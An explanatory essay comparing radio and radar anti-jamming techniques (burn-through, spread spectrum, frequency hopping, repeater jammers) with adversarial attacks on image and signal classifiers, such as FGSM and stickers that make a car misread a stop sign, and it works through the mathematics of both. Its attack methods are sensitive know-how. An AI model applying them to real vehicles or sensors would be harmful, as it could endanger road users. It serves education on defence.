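# Anti-jamming and adversarial robustness: what electronic counter-countermeasures can teach the defence of learned systems

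## Jamming, decoys and adversarial inputs: the basic ideas

Electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM), or electronic protection, are methods that keep radios, radars and missile seekers working while an enemy tries to jam or deceive them. The enemy's methods, which include jamming, deception and decoys, are called electronic countermeasures (ECM). Armed forces have fought this contest since the first years of wireless. Adversarial machine learning is a much younger field that deals with a similar opponent, one who alters the input of a learned model, such as an image classifier, so that the model makes a mistake.

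Both fields now apply to the same equipment. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alhajjar (2022) reports that armed forces used computer vision in Iraq and Syria to pick out people and objects of interest, although nobody had designed the underlying techniques to compete with intelligent opponents. Engineers of military radios and radars have assumed such opponents for decades, so their defences are an obvious place to look for ideas. However, those defences depend on particular physical conditions that may not hold for a camera or a chatbot.

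### Jamming, deception and decoys

Jamming buries a wanted signal under an unwanted one. On 13 July 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, Russian wireless stations in Port Arthur and on light cruisers transmitted meaningless noise. This interrupted radio traffic between Japanese battleships that were trying to coordinate a bombardment.

Deception supplies a false signal. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse, so an aircraft can appear farther away than it is by carrying a device that receives the pulse and sends back a copy a little late. A decoy is an object that gives the sensor a false target. In July 1943, British bombers raiding Hamburg dropped clouds of aluminium strips, which the British codenamed Window and the Americans called chaff. The strips returned confusing echoes to German radars.

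The US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) calls noise jamming "concealment" and deception "forgery", and adds that engineers loosely call almost any such transmission jamming. Continuous noise hides the target's range but reveals the jammer's direction, and the radar's crew can tell that something is wrong. A good forgery gives the crew a clean but false picture. Most attacks on learned classifiers resemble forgery because the model returns an ordinary-looking answer and nothing marks it as an error.

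In an early example of ECCM, Germany raised the power of its radio transmitters during the Second World War to override British jamming. Engineers call this burning through. It remains a standard method, and the power it requires can be calculated.

### Decibels and the jammer-to-signal ratio

Signal strengths in radio and radar span such large ranges that engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two powers:

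dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₂ / P₁)

Ten times the power is 10 dB, a hundred times is 20 dB and a thousand times is 30 dB. Doubling the power adds about 3 dB. A negative figure means P₂ is the weaker of the two, so −10 dB is one tenth. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, an engineer can follow a signal from transmitter to receiver by adding the gains and subtracting the losses. Absolute power is usually measured relative to one milliwatt and written in dBm, so 1 watt is 30 dBm and 10 kilowatts is 70 dBm.

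The jammer-to-signal ratio (J/S) is the strength of the interference at the receiver divided by that of the wanted signal. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 20 dB the interference is a hundred times stronger. In a radio link, S is the power that arrives from the sender. In a radar, S is the echo of the radar's own pulse, and this puts the radar at a disadvantage. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance R. The jammer's signal makes the trip once and weakens only with the square. For a jammer on the target itself, dividing one by the other gives:

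J/S = (Pj × Gj × 4π × R²) / (Pt × Gt × σ)

Pj and Pt are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the radar. Gj and Gt are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the other. σ is the target's radar cross-section, an area that expresses how well the target reflects radar signals.

The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division gives an example in which a radar transmits 70 dBm through an antenna with a gain of 40 dB after cable losses. An aircraft 31 km away, with a cross-section of 9 square metres, carries a 30 dBm jammer that loses 5 dB in its cable and antenna. Power and antenna together give the jammer 25 dBm and the radar 110 dBm, a difference of 85 dB in the radar's favour. The target's cross-section strengthens the echo, which lowers the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) by another 9.54 dB. The factor 4π then raises it by 10.99 dB and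 the squared distance by 89.8 dB, which leaves a J/S of about 6.25 dB. The signal of a one-watt jammer therefore reaches the radar about four times as strong as the echo of the radar's own ten-kilowatt transmission. J/S falls by 6 dB each time the distance halves, so with these figures the two are equally strong at about 15 km. The radar will usually detect the aircraft before that, because jamming normally has to exceed the echo by some margin to hide it. The distance at which detection becomes possible is called the burn-through range. If this jammer needed a margin of 10 dB, it would already be too weak to hide the aircraft at 31 km.

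A high J/S does not guarantee a successful attack. Different jamming techniques need different ratios against the same radar, and in some modern radars an excessive ratio switches on anti-jamming modes or causes the processor to ignore the jamming. A receiver that shares a secret code with its sender can also tolerate a J/S well above 0 dB because of processing gain, the factor by which using the code improves the ratio of signal to interference.

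### What a learned classifier computes

A learned classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel brightness values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as stop sign, speed limit and no entry. Its answer is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm runs the model on correctly labelled examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. During deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model assigns classes to new inputs.

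The adjustment relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the loss rises or falls as each quantity increases. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (3, −2). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 increases the loss by about 0.03, and lowering the second by 0.01 increases it by about 0.02 more. The training algorithm changes the parameters to lower the loss, using the gradient with respect to them, but an attacker can use the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels and raise the loss.

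An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, give the usual definition. Let f be the classifier and x an input whose true label is y. An adversarial example x′ is an input close to x for which f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants f(x′) = y*, where y* is a particular wrong label.

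Researchers mostly measure how close x′ is to x with a norm of the difference δ = x′ − x. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget is the largest norm the attacker is allowed. With an L∞ budget of 8 on the common brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every pixel in the picture but none by more than 8 steps, a change most people would overlook.

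The perturbation budget in machine learning is only partly analogous to J/S. Both describe how much interference the defender has to withstand, but J/S follows from transmitter power, antennas and distance, so an enemy who wants to raise it must build a bigger jammer or move closer. A perturbation budget is a researcher's assumption, often a stand-in for "a person would not notice", and a real attacker need not stay within it.

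Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and look at the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. The designer of an adaptive attack knows which defence is in place and plans around it.

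Keeping a model's internals private protects it less than it may seem to. An attacker with black-box access can estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. According to NIST, recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, build an adversarial example against it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of inputs built to fool one model to fool others.

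### An altered road sign

The best-known physical example is a stop sign with stickers on it. Eykholt and colleagues aimed to make a classifier label a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They chose road signs partly because the threat is realistic, since an attacker may have no way into a car's computer but can easily walk up to a sign.

A pattern computed for one digital image would fail in this setting because the camera's distance and angle change constantly, the sensor does not pick up faint alterations, the attacker cannot control the background, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The researchers therefore collected images of the sign under many conditions, added synthetic variations in brightness and position, and searched for a single pattern that pushed the classifier towards the wrong label on average across all the images. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches that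 resembled graffiti, and an extra optimisation term penalised colours that a printer cannot produce. With the black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. This was a white-box attack on a classifier that the researchers had built themselves.

Stickers on a stop sign also show that a norm can describe a real attack poorly. They turn patches of red into black or white, which would exceed any small L∞ bound, yet a passing driver sees only a vandalised sign. In practice, the attacker is limited by the area of the stickers and the need to avoid suspicion.

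Such patterns also affect models they were not designed for. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) built sticker attacks against one classifier of German road signs and tested four others on the altered images. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on clean images to 50–67% on the altered ones. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists printed patches among the major concerns for newer driving systems that combine a camera with a large language model.

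Commercial cars are harder to attack than laboratory classifiers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that hide a sign from the system on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, although the attacks could be completely reliable against certain functions. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when detection is possible. The stop sign example shows that such attacks can work, but it is a poor guide to how often they would.

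### Who controls the signal

NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a comparison with anti-jamming, it helps to sort systems instead by how much the defender controls at the signal's source.

A radio link has a cooperating sender, a transmitter on the defender's side that can share a secret with the receiver. A radar has no cooperating sender, but it is an active sensor, which emits its own signal and reads the echo. A lidar is also an active sensor, but it uses laser light instead of radio waves. A heat-seeking missile and an ordinary camera are passive sensors, which only receive what the scene gives off.

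| System | Who holds a secret? | Who shapes the signal? | What limits the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link (cooperating sender) | Sender and receiver, who share a code | The sender | Power, distance and ignorance of the code |
| Radar or lidar (active sensor) | The sensor alone, until it transmits | The sensor shapes the pulse; the target shapes the echo | Power, and the time needed to copy or predict the pulse |
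| Heat seeker or camera (passive sensor) | At most the receiver, about its own processing | The scene, including anything the attacker has put there | Materials, viewing conditions and sometimes the need to escape notice |

Active sensors are difficult to protect through secrecy. A radar can change its frequency or timing without warning, and an enemy who guesses wrong wastes the effort. But the pulse must reach the target to be useful, and equipment there can record it, so the secret lasts only until the enemy's electronics respond.

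Passive sensors give the attacker the most freedom, and the military has reasons to use them where that freedom is greatest. Alhajjar points out that commanders most want autonomous systems in areas the enemy holds or contests, because those areas are the most dangerous for soldiers, and that the enemy has the most control over the environment there.

A learned model can process the output of any of these sensors, and its place in the table depends on who is trying to communicate with whom. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) covers neural networks that identify a signal's modulation, the scheme by which a radio wave carries data. In the civilian case, an adversarial perturbation is a form of jamming. An eavesdropper near the transmitter decodes the signal and transmits the perturbation in real time, which works only if the sender keeps the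 same modulation for a while. In the military case, a surveillance receiver monitors enemy units' transmissions. The network may be identical, but the sender is now the opponent of whoever runs the classifier and will share no code with it. Language models are a mixed case, since part of their input comes from an operator who could mark it as genuine and part may come from web pages that strangers wrote.

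Many ECCM methods depend on a code known at both ends, a pulse the defender chooses, or an enemy with limited power. A camera pointed at a stop sign has no code to check and sends no pulse, and its attacker needs only a printer. The question is therefore which anti-jamming defences depend on conditions that learned systems lack, and which would work without them. Few published works compare the two fields, so much of the answer has to come from examining how each defence works and asking what it would lose without the secret, the control of the signal or the limit on the attacker.

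## How spread spectrum defeats a stronger jammer

Spread spectrum lets a radio link keep working when the jammer's signal is stronger at the receiver than the sender's. The sender uses a secret code to spread each bit over far more bandwidth than the data need, and a receiver with the same code reverses the spreading. Simple mathematics shows what happens if the code leaks or the interference has unlimited power.

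### From paper rolls to noise wheels

Spread spectrum has no single inventor. *The Origins of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Scholtz, 1982) reports that the earliest patent the US Patent Office classes under this heading dates from 1924. In it, Alfred Goldsmith proposed sending over a range of frequencies to counteract fading, not jamming. Willem Broertjes of Amsterdam added secrecy in a 1929 application. His patent, *Method of maintaining secrecy in the transmission of wireless telegraphic messages* (Broertjes, 1932), describes sending Morse code on a group of frequencies known only to the sender and receiver, changing among them at will, and transmitting on dummy frequencies in between to confuse eavesdroppers. *Further Notes and Anecdotes on Spread-Spectrum Origins* (Price, 1983) adds a 1930 invention in which the receiver generated its own copy of the reference needed to undo the spreading,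 as receivers in most later systems do.

The best-known patent is by the composer George Antheil and the film actress Hedy Lamarr, who signed it with her married name, Markey. They wanted to protect radio-controlled torpedoes, because an enemy could quickly find the control signal's frequency and block it by sending false signals on that frequency. *Secret communication system* (Markey and Antheil, 1942) proposed putting matching rolls of perforated paper, like those in a player piano, in the ship and the torpedo. Clockwork motors would turn the rolls at the same speed, and the holes would retune the transmitter and receiver together among as many as 88 frequencies. In the version they drew, the ship has seven channels and the torpedo listens on only four, so the ship can send false commands on the other three.

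Changing frequencies for secrecy was therefore at least a decade old, and the patent describes the remote control of torpedoes as old. Lamarr and Antheil's contribution was to use hopping to protect a control link from jamming, and to design a mechanism that kept the transmitter and receiver in step. Their patent claims cover only that mechanism, with its moving record strips.

Codes that resemble noise came out of secret work after the Second World War. In 1939, engineers at the German firm Telefunken had already tested a telephone link that masked speech with noise from slotted discs and removed the noise with matching discs at the far end. That system had a shared secret but did not widen the signal, so it offered privacy without processing gain. At the American company ITT, Mortimer Rogoff picked 1,440 numbers from the Manhattan telephone directory, plotted digits from them around a circle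 and copied the drawing onto film. Turning the film in front of a light produced a noise-like signal that an identical wheel could reproduce elsewhere. ITT tested the wheels between California and New Jersey in late 1952. One of the engineers told Scholtz that during a magnetic storm their 25-watt signal got through when a conventional 50-kilowatt transmitter could not.

*Spread Spectrum*, by the historians' group Mercurians, links the growing demand for jam-proof radio to the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 and the Korean War. In 1950 Project Hartwell, a secret study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described several ways to hide naval messages in noise-like signals. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then developed the F9C, a teleprinter link that the US Army began installing overseas in 1958.

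Frequency hopping reached the US Navy through BLADES, a system Sylvania started developing in 1955. According to Scholtz, a ship evidently carried BLADES into the 1962 blockade of Cuba, but an order to keep radio silence prevented any test. The University of Houston instead repeats the popular story that the Navy first used hopping in that blockade. In 1963, BLADES gave the command ship Mount McKinley its only useful link during deliberate jamming in the Mediterranean.

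### Direct sequence, step by step

In direct-sequence spread spectrum, each data bit is +1 or −1, and the code is a much faster sequence of +1s and −1s, called chips. The sender multiplies the bit by each chip in turn. Because the chips change so quickly, the product occupies a much wider band than the data alone.

The jammer adds its own signal on the way. The receiver then multiplies everything it has received by the same code, chip by chip, which reverses the sign wherever the code is −1 and changes nothing where it is +1. The data have now been multiplied by the code twice, and since (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1, they return to their original form. The jamming has been multiplied only once, so it comes out scrambled. Finally, the receiver adds up the chips in each bit, which acts as a narrow filter. The data accumulate and the scrambled jamming mostly cancels.

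Suppose the sender transmits the bit +1 with eight chips, and the jammer sends a constant −3. The jammer has three times the signal's amplitude and therefore nine times its energy.

| Chip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent (bit × code) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Received (with −3 added) | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Multiplied by the code again | −2 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +4 | −2 | +4 | −2 |

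The last row adds up to +2, which is positive, so the receiver correctly decides on +1. Without a code, every received value would have been 1 − 3 = −2, and the receiver would have wrongly decided on −1 from a total of −16.

The jamming cancels fully only if the code has equal numbers of +1s and −1s, and with eight chips that balance depends a good deal on luck. Of the 256 possible eight-chip codes, 37 have at least six +1s, and any of those would have let the jammer cause an error. The error rate is therefore about 14%, and it falls as the number of chips rises.

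### Where the processing gain comes from

*Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) derives the benefit for any number of chips and any shape of jamming. It treats the signal as a point in n-dimensional space. In direct sequence, each chip of a bit is one dimension.

Let the bit have energy E_b, spread evenly over n chips. Each chip value s_k is then either +√(E_b/n) or −√(E_b/n), and the code chooses the sign at random. The jammer adds a value J_k to each chip. It may choose these values however it likes, as long as their squares add up to no more than its total energy, E_J. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the known s_k and adds:

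U = Σ (s_k + J_k) × s_k = E_b + Σ J_k s_k

The first term is the wanted signal. In the second, each J_k has a random sign attached, so the average is zero. The typical size of this term follows from its variance. The signs of different chips are independent, so the cross terms vanish and leave:

variance of U = Σ J_k² × (E_b/n) = E_J × E_b / n

The signal-to-noise ratio after processing is the square of the average divided by the variance:

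E_b² / (E_J × E_b / n) = n × (E_b / E_J)

Spreading has multiplied the ratio of signal energy to jamming energy by n. Pickholtz and colleagues also treat the general case, in which the sender chooses among D equally likely signals that occupy D separate dimensions. Averaging over the choice divides both the mean and the variance by D, so the gain becomes n/D. This ratio, called the processing gain, is the number of dimensions the jammer has to search divided by the number the message needs. In radio terms, it is roughly the bandwidth of the spread signal divided by the bandwidth of the data.

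The individual J_k no longer appear in the result, so a jammer that puts all its energy into one chip produces the same signal-to-noise ratio as one that spreads it over all of them. This assumes that the jammer's total energy is finite and that its signal is independent of the code. The receiver must also have the code and keep it exactly synchronised with the sender's.

The first assumption does not hold for white noise, which has the same energy in every dimension and therefore no limit on its total power. If each dimension contributes noise energy η/2, where η is the usual measure of noise density, then n dimensions contribute n × η/2. Substituting this for E_J gives n × E_b / (n × η/2) = 2E_b/η, which does not depend on n. Spreading the signal gives n chances to average out the noise but also lets in n times as much of it. Spreading therefore does nothing against a receiver's ordinary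 thermal noise. It works against a jammer because the jammer has a fixed amount of energy to divide among the dimensions.

In a numerical example, Pickholtz and colleagues take the jammer from the table, which has nine times the energy of the bit, and raise the number of chips to 200. The ratio after processing is 200/9, or about 22. To cause an error, the jammer needs a code in which at least 134 of the 200 chips have the same sign as the bit it wants to flip. They prove that this happens fewer than 7.6 times in a million and estimate the true rate at 1.5 in a million. Counting the codes exactly gives about 0.9 in a million, whereas the same jammer would flip every +1 on an unspread link.

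### How much jamming a real link can stand

A link needs more than a signal slightly stronger than the jamming left after processing, so engineers subtract what the receiver requires. The jamming margin, in decibels, is:

jamming margin = processing gain − required signal-to-noise ratio − losses

With 200 chips per bit, the processing gain is 23 dB. An error rate of one in a million requires about 13.5 dB after processing. With no losses, this leaves a margin of 9.5 dB, so the link can withstand a jammer about nine times as strong as the signal, as in the example. If imperfect equipment costs 2 dB, the margin falls to 7.5 dB, enough for a jammer 5.6 times as strong. Accepting one error in a thousand lowers the requirement to 9.8 dB and, with the same 2 dB loss, raises the margin to 11.2 dB, or about 13 times.

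Large margins require a lot of bandwidth. To withstand a jammer a thousand times as strong as the signal (30 dB) at an error rate of one in a million, with the same losses, a link needs a processing gain of 45.5 dB, or about 35,000 chips per bit. Sending even 1,000 bits per second would then take 35 million chips per second. If bandwidth is limited, the sender has to lower the bit rate.

The losses can be serious, and some come from flaws that a jammer can look for. In the 1950s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed a direct-sequence link for guiding missiles, and in late 1954 it set up a separate group to find ways to attack it. Early tests exposed weaknesses to certain narrow-band jammers, and most of the weaknesses came from the circuits that multiplied the received signal by the code. If such a circuit has a slight bias, it multiplies by the code plus a small constant, and the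 constant lets a faint copy of the jamming through unscrambled. JPL eventually built multipliers good enough for gains of nearly 40 dB. A strong jammer can also overload the receiver's input before the multiplication. The derivation assumes that signal and jamming simply add, which is not true in an overloaded circuit.

The F9C shows how far performance in practice can fall below the theoretical figure. It had slightly more than 200 signal dimensions per bit, which gave it a potential gain of 23 dB. But long-distance radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and arrive by several paths with different delays. An ordinary receiver collected energy from all of these paths, while the F9C could use only one because its code had to line up exactly. In trials across the United States in 1955, an ordinary system with two separated antennas significantly outperformed it. After engineers added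 a second correlator to pick up another path, the F9C tolerated on average about 17 dB more jamming than the ordinary system. It reached the full 23 dB only with a device called Rake, which lined up the signals from many paths and combined them.

### Frequency hopping and its weak point

In frequency hopping, the sender transmits on one narrow channel at a time and the code selects the next channel. A receiver with the code changes channels in step. If the link sends one bit per hop and has N channels, the processing gain is N. With 100 channels, a jammer that covers all of them can put only a hundredth of its power into each, so the gain is 20 dB.

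The jammer does better by putting all its power into one channel. Many hopping radios send each bit as one of two tones, one for 1 and the other for 0, and the receiver chooses the louder. If a strong jammer is on the tone that the sender did not use, the receiver gets the bit wrong. This happens about once in every N hops, so with 100 channels roughly one bit in a hundred is wrong, which Pickholtz and colleagues call unacceptable. A more powerful transmitter does not help until its signal exceeds the jammer's full strength on that channel.

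Between one channel and all of them lies partial-band jamming, in which the jammer covers a fraction ρ of the band. Pickholtz and colleagues describe a model in which every hop into the covered part has jamming on both tones. Let x be the energy of a bit divided by the density that the jamming would have if it covered the whole band. Concentrating the power makes it 1/ρ times as dense, and the error rate for a standard two-tone receiver is:

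error rate = (ρ/2) × e^(−ρx/2)

When x = 20 and the jammer covers the whole band (ρ = 1), about 2 bits in 100,000 are wrong. If the jammer spreads the same total power over only a tenth of the band, nearly 2 in 100 are wrong, a rate some 800 times higher. If the sender then doubles its energy, the error rate under full-band jamming drops to one in a billion, but a jammer that narrows its coverage to a twentieth of the band still causes errors in nearly one bit in a hundred. When the jammer uses the best choice of ρ, the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the signal's energy, whereas under full-band jamming it falls exponentially.

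Processing gain describes the ratio of signal to jamming averaged over all hops, but a clever jammer damages some hops more than others. Direct sequence has the same problem with a jammer that transmits in short, intense pulses.

The remedy is an error-correcting code, which lets the message survive the loss of a few bits. The simplest code sends each bit three times on different hops, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, two or more of the three are wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 1 time in 100,000. Better codes achieve this with fewer extra bits. BLADES used one that turned 5 data bits into 15 transmitted bits and could correct any three errors among them. At a 1% error rate, four or more errors occur in about one block in 80,000. The code also cuts the data rate to a third.

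These figures assume that errors occur independently. If several bits of the same block travel on one hop, a single jammed channel can destroy them together. One BLADES mode sent five bits per hop, so losing one hop could cause more errors than the three the code could correct. Sylvania's engineers solved this with a circuit they called the noodle slicer. It held five blocks at once and put one bit from each into every hop, so a jammed hop damaged only one bit in each block. This technique, generally called interleaving, spreads the same number of lost bits across several blocks so that the error-correcting code can repair them.

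### When the jammer has the code

The second assumption of the derivation was that the jammer's signal is independent of the code. Suppose the code leaks, and the jammer can time its transmission to arrive in step with the sender's. It can then choose J_k = −s_k for every chip, the sender's code turned upside down. The interference term becomes:

Σ J_k s_k = −Σ s_k² = −E_b

The receiver's total is now E_b − E_b = 0. The jammer has erased the bit with the same energy the sender used to transmit it, whether the bit was spread over 200 chips or 200,000. With slightly more energy, the jammer flips the bit.

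The jammer does not need to know what the sender is transmitting. If it keeps sending the same inverted code, it flips every +1 and strengthens every −1. The receiver then reads only −1s, and the message cannot be recovered.

For any jamming energy E_J, a jammer without the code produces an interference term whose typical size is √(E_J × E_b / n). With the code, the term can reach √(E_J × E_b), the maximum for those energies. In the example with 200 chips and a jammer with nine times the bit's energy, the typical size without the code is 0.21 times the bit's energy, and the maximum with it is 3 times. To do as much damage without the code, the jammer would need n times the energy, a factor equal to the processing gain. All the protection therefore comes from the jammer not knowing the code. Pickholtz and colleagues discuss only radio, but the difference between aligned and unaligned interference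 also matters for classifiers, since a white-box attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel.

An opponent can learn a code without stealing it. The usual generator is a linear feedback shift register, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step the contents move along one place, the last cell supplies the next bit of the code, and the sum of certain cells (counting 1 + 1 as 0) goes into the first. With a suitable choice of those cells, a register of r cells takes 2^r − 1 steps to repeat, which is about 10³⁰ steps for 100 cells. The output also looks random, because 0s and 1s are almost equally common and half of all runs of identical bits have length one, a quarter have length two, and so on.

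But each new bit is a simple sum of earlier ones, so an eavesdropper can write down equations for the unknown connections and contents. Pickholtz and colleagues calculate that an eavesdropper with 198 consecutive bits from the 100-cell register can reconstruct its entire sequence by solving 198 linear equations, which was already easy for a large computer in 1982. A sequence can pass many statistical tests for randomness and still be predictable to an opponent who knows what kind of machine produced it. Designers therefore combined the cells in nonlinear ways. How secure the code had to be was a matter of dispute for the ARC-50, a direct-sequence aircraft radio of the 1950s. The US National Security Agency insisted that an anti-jamming code had to be as secure as a cipher, and Lincoln Laboratory had shown that the proposed one was easy to break. The Air Force engineer Lloyd Higginbotham thought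 the criticism unfair, because the radio was still better than anything else available.

Some early spread spectrum systems transmitted the spreading signal itself on a second channel, because keeping two code generators in step was difficult. The receiver used this signal to recover the data. This method, called transmitted reference, can use true random noise as the spreading signal. An eavesdropper can't predict the noise but can receive it from the second channel. According to Scholtz, the system has no anti-jamming advantage once the jammer has access to both channels.

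The attack is also easy, because the receiver accepts any two signals that match and the jammer can supply its own pair. Bernard Pankowski, an army captain at MIT, pointed out in a secret thesis that two plain sine waves separated by the right frequency would do. He proposed hopping one of the two channels in a secret pattern, which would have made the system depend on a shared secret again. Lincoln Laboratory confirmed the weakness in its own tests and abandoned transmitted reference in favour of codes stored at both ends. More generally, a reference that arrives through the same open channel as the message cannot authenticate it, because anyone who can forge the message can also forge the reference.

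### Repeater jammers

A repeater jammer receives the spread signal, amplifies it and retransmits it with the code intact, so it does not need to work out the code. The interference is then no longer independent of the code, and the protection might seem lost.

Delay protects the link from a jammer that repeats the sender's signal. A good spreading code matches itself only when the two copies line up exactly. For a shift-register code of length L, comparing the code with itself gives a score of 1 when the copies are in step and −1/L when they are out of step by one or more whole chips. A repeated signal that arrives even one chip late therefore affects the receiver much like any other jamming. Magnavox's version of the ARC-50 sent 5 million chips per second, so each chip lasted 0.2 microseconds, in which time a radio wave travels 60 metres. For its signal to arrive less than one chip late,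 a repeater has to retransmit almost instantly and lie almost on the straight line between sender and receiver. The equivalent against frequency hopping is a follower jammer, which has to find each new frequency before the sender leaves it.

A repeater could store the signal and replay it when the code repeated. JPL prevented this by using a code that took longer to repeat than the missile's flight lasted. Its engineers then noticed that adding a linear shift-register sequence to a delayed copy of itself produces the same sequence at a different delay, so a jammer might be able to assemble a copy that runs ahead of the sender. In 1955 JPL hired a graduate student, Lloyd Welch, to study nonlinear codes without this property.

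A delayed copy of the signal is harmless to a communications receiver, which can reject it because it arrives late. A radar cannot reject echoes for being late, because genuine ones are delayed too. Scholtz points out that a repeater carried by the target can create false echoes even when the radar transmits pure noise.

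## Why tiny input changes defeat a classifier

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to tiny input changes because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had suspected they were too non-linear to behave predictably. In the paper's account, a model with many inputs adds up many small contributions, and an attacker who knows the sign of each one can make them all push the output in the same direction. A jammer who has the spreading code can likewise make the small contributions of its signal add up in the receiver.

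### A small push on every pixel

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of input values and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score changes by Σ w_k δ_k, whatever the original image was.

Suppose δ has length e, measured with the L2 norm. The sum is largest when δ points in the same direction as the weight vector w, and the score then changes by e|w|, where |w| is the length of w. Random noise of the same length does far less. Its squared values add up to e², so each averages e²/d. The cross terms cancel on average, as they do for a jammer without the code, and leave:

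average of (Σ w_k δ_k)² = Σ w_k² × e²/d = e²|w|²/d

For a linear classifier with weights w and d inputs, random noise of length e typically changes the score by e|w|/√d. An attacker who knows w can change the score by e|w|, which is √d times as much, with a perturbation of the same length. To match that, the noise would have to be √d times as long, which means d times as powerful.

| Input | Values (d) | Advantage in score (√d) | Advantage in power |
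|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal, 128 samples of two numbers each | 256 | 16 | 24 dB |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 55 | 35 dB |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 52 dB |

Goodfellow and colleagues worked with an L∞ budget of ε, which means that no input value can change by more than ε. An attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have an average size m and there are d input values, the score changes by ε × m × d, so the effect grows with the number of values even though the change to each stays the same. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by one step on the 255-step brightness scale, the score moves by 0.12 in the small image and by 5.9 in the large one. If the signs of the changes were random, the score would typically move by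 0.002 and 0.015.

Close to any given input, a neural network's gradient can stand in for the weights of a linear model, even though the network is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, it made a network that read handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of images, and the network's average confidence in these errors was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. On photographs, the method changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

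Training on random noise did little to help. A digit classifier trained on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images. Such noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so it gives the network very little training against perturbations that do.

### The same sum as in spread spectrum

Jamming J adds Σ J_k s_k to the output of a direct-sequence receiver with code s, just as an input change δ adds Σ δ_k w_k to the score of a linear classifier with weights w. The classifier's results therefore carry over to the receiver if we replace the weights with the code, e² with the jamming energy E_J, |w|² with the bit energy E_b, and d with the number of chips per bit, n. The damage from a jammer that has the code is then √(E_J × E_b), which corresponds to e|w|, and the typical damage from a jammer without it is √(E_J × E_b / n), which corresponds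 to e|w|/√d. A link with 3,072 chips per bit has a processing gain of 35 dB, the same as the attacker's advantage over noise in the small image.

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data. Comparing the formula for this effect with the one for jamming shows that high dimension helps whichever side knows the direction. That is normally the defender in radio, but in a white-box attack it is the attacker, because the gradient reveals the direction as a leaked code would in radio.

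A radio link can recover from a leak by changing its code, since the sender changes at the same time. A classifier can change much less, because its weights have to match whatever distinguishes one class from another in the world, such as the appearance of a stop sign, and that stays the same when the weights change.

### Curved boundaries and partial knowledge

The formula for random noise assumes a flat boundary between classes. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended it to boundaries that curve gently. They proved that if r is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary, then with high probability the distance to the boundary in a random direction is √d × r, up to a constant factor.

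They also considered an attacker with partial knowledge, who searches for the best perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum length r, or ten times r if m is 1% of d. For the large image, that takes 20 dB more power than the full attack but still 32 dB less than random noise. Similarly, a jammer who knows 1% of the chips and puts all its energy into those would remove about 32 of the 52 dB of processing gain from a link with 150,528 chips per bit.

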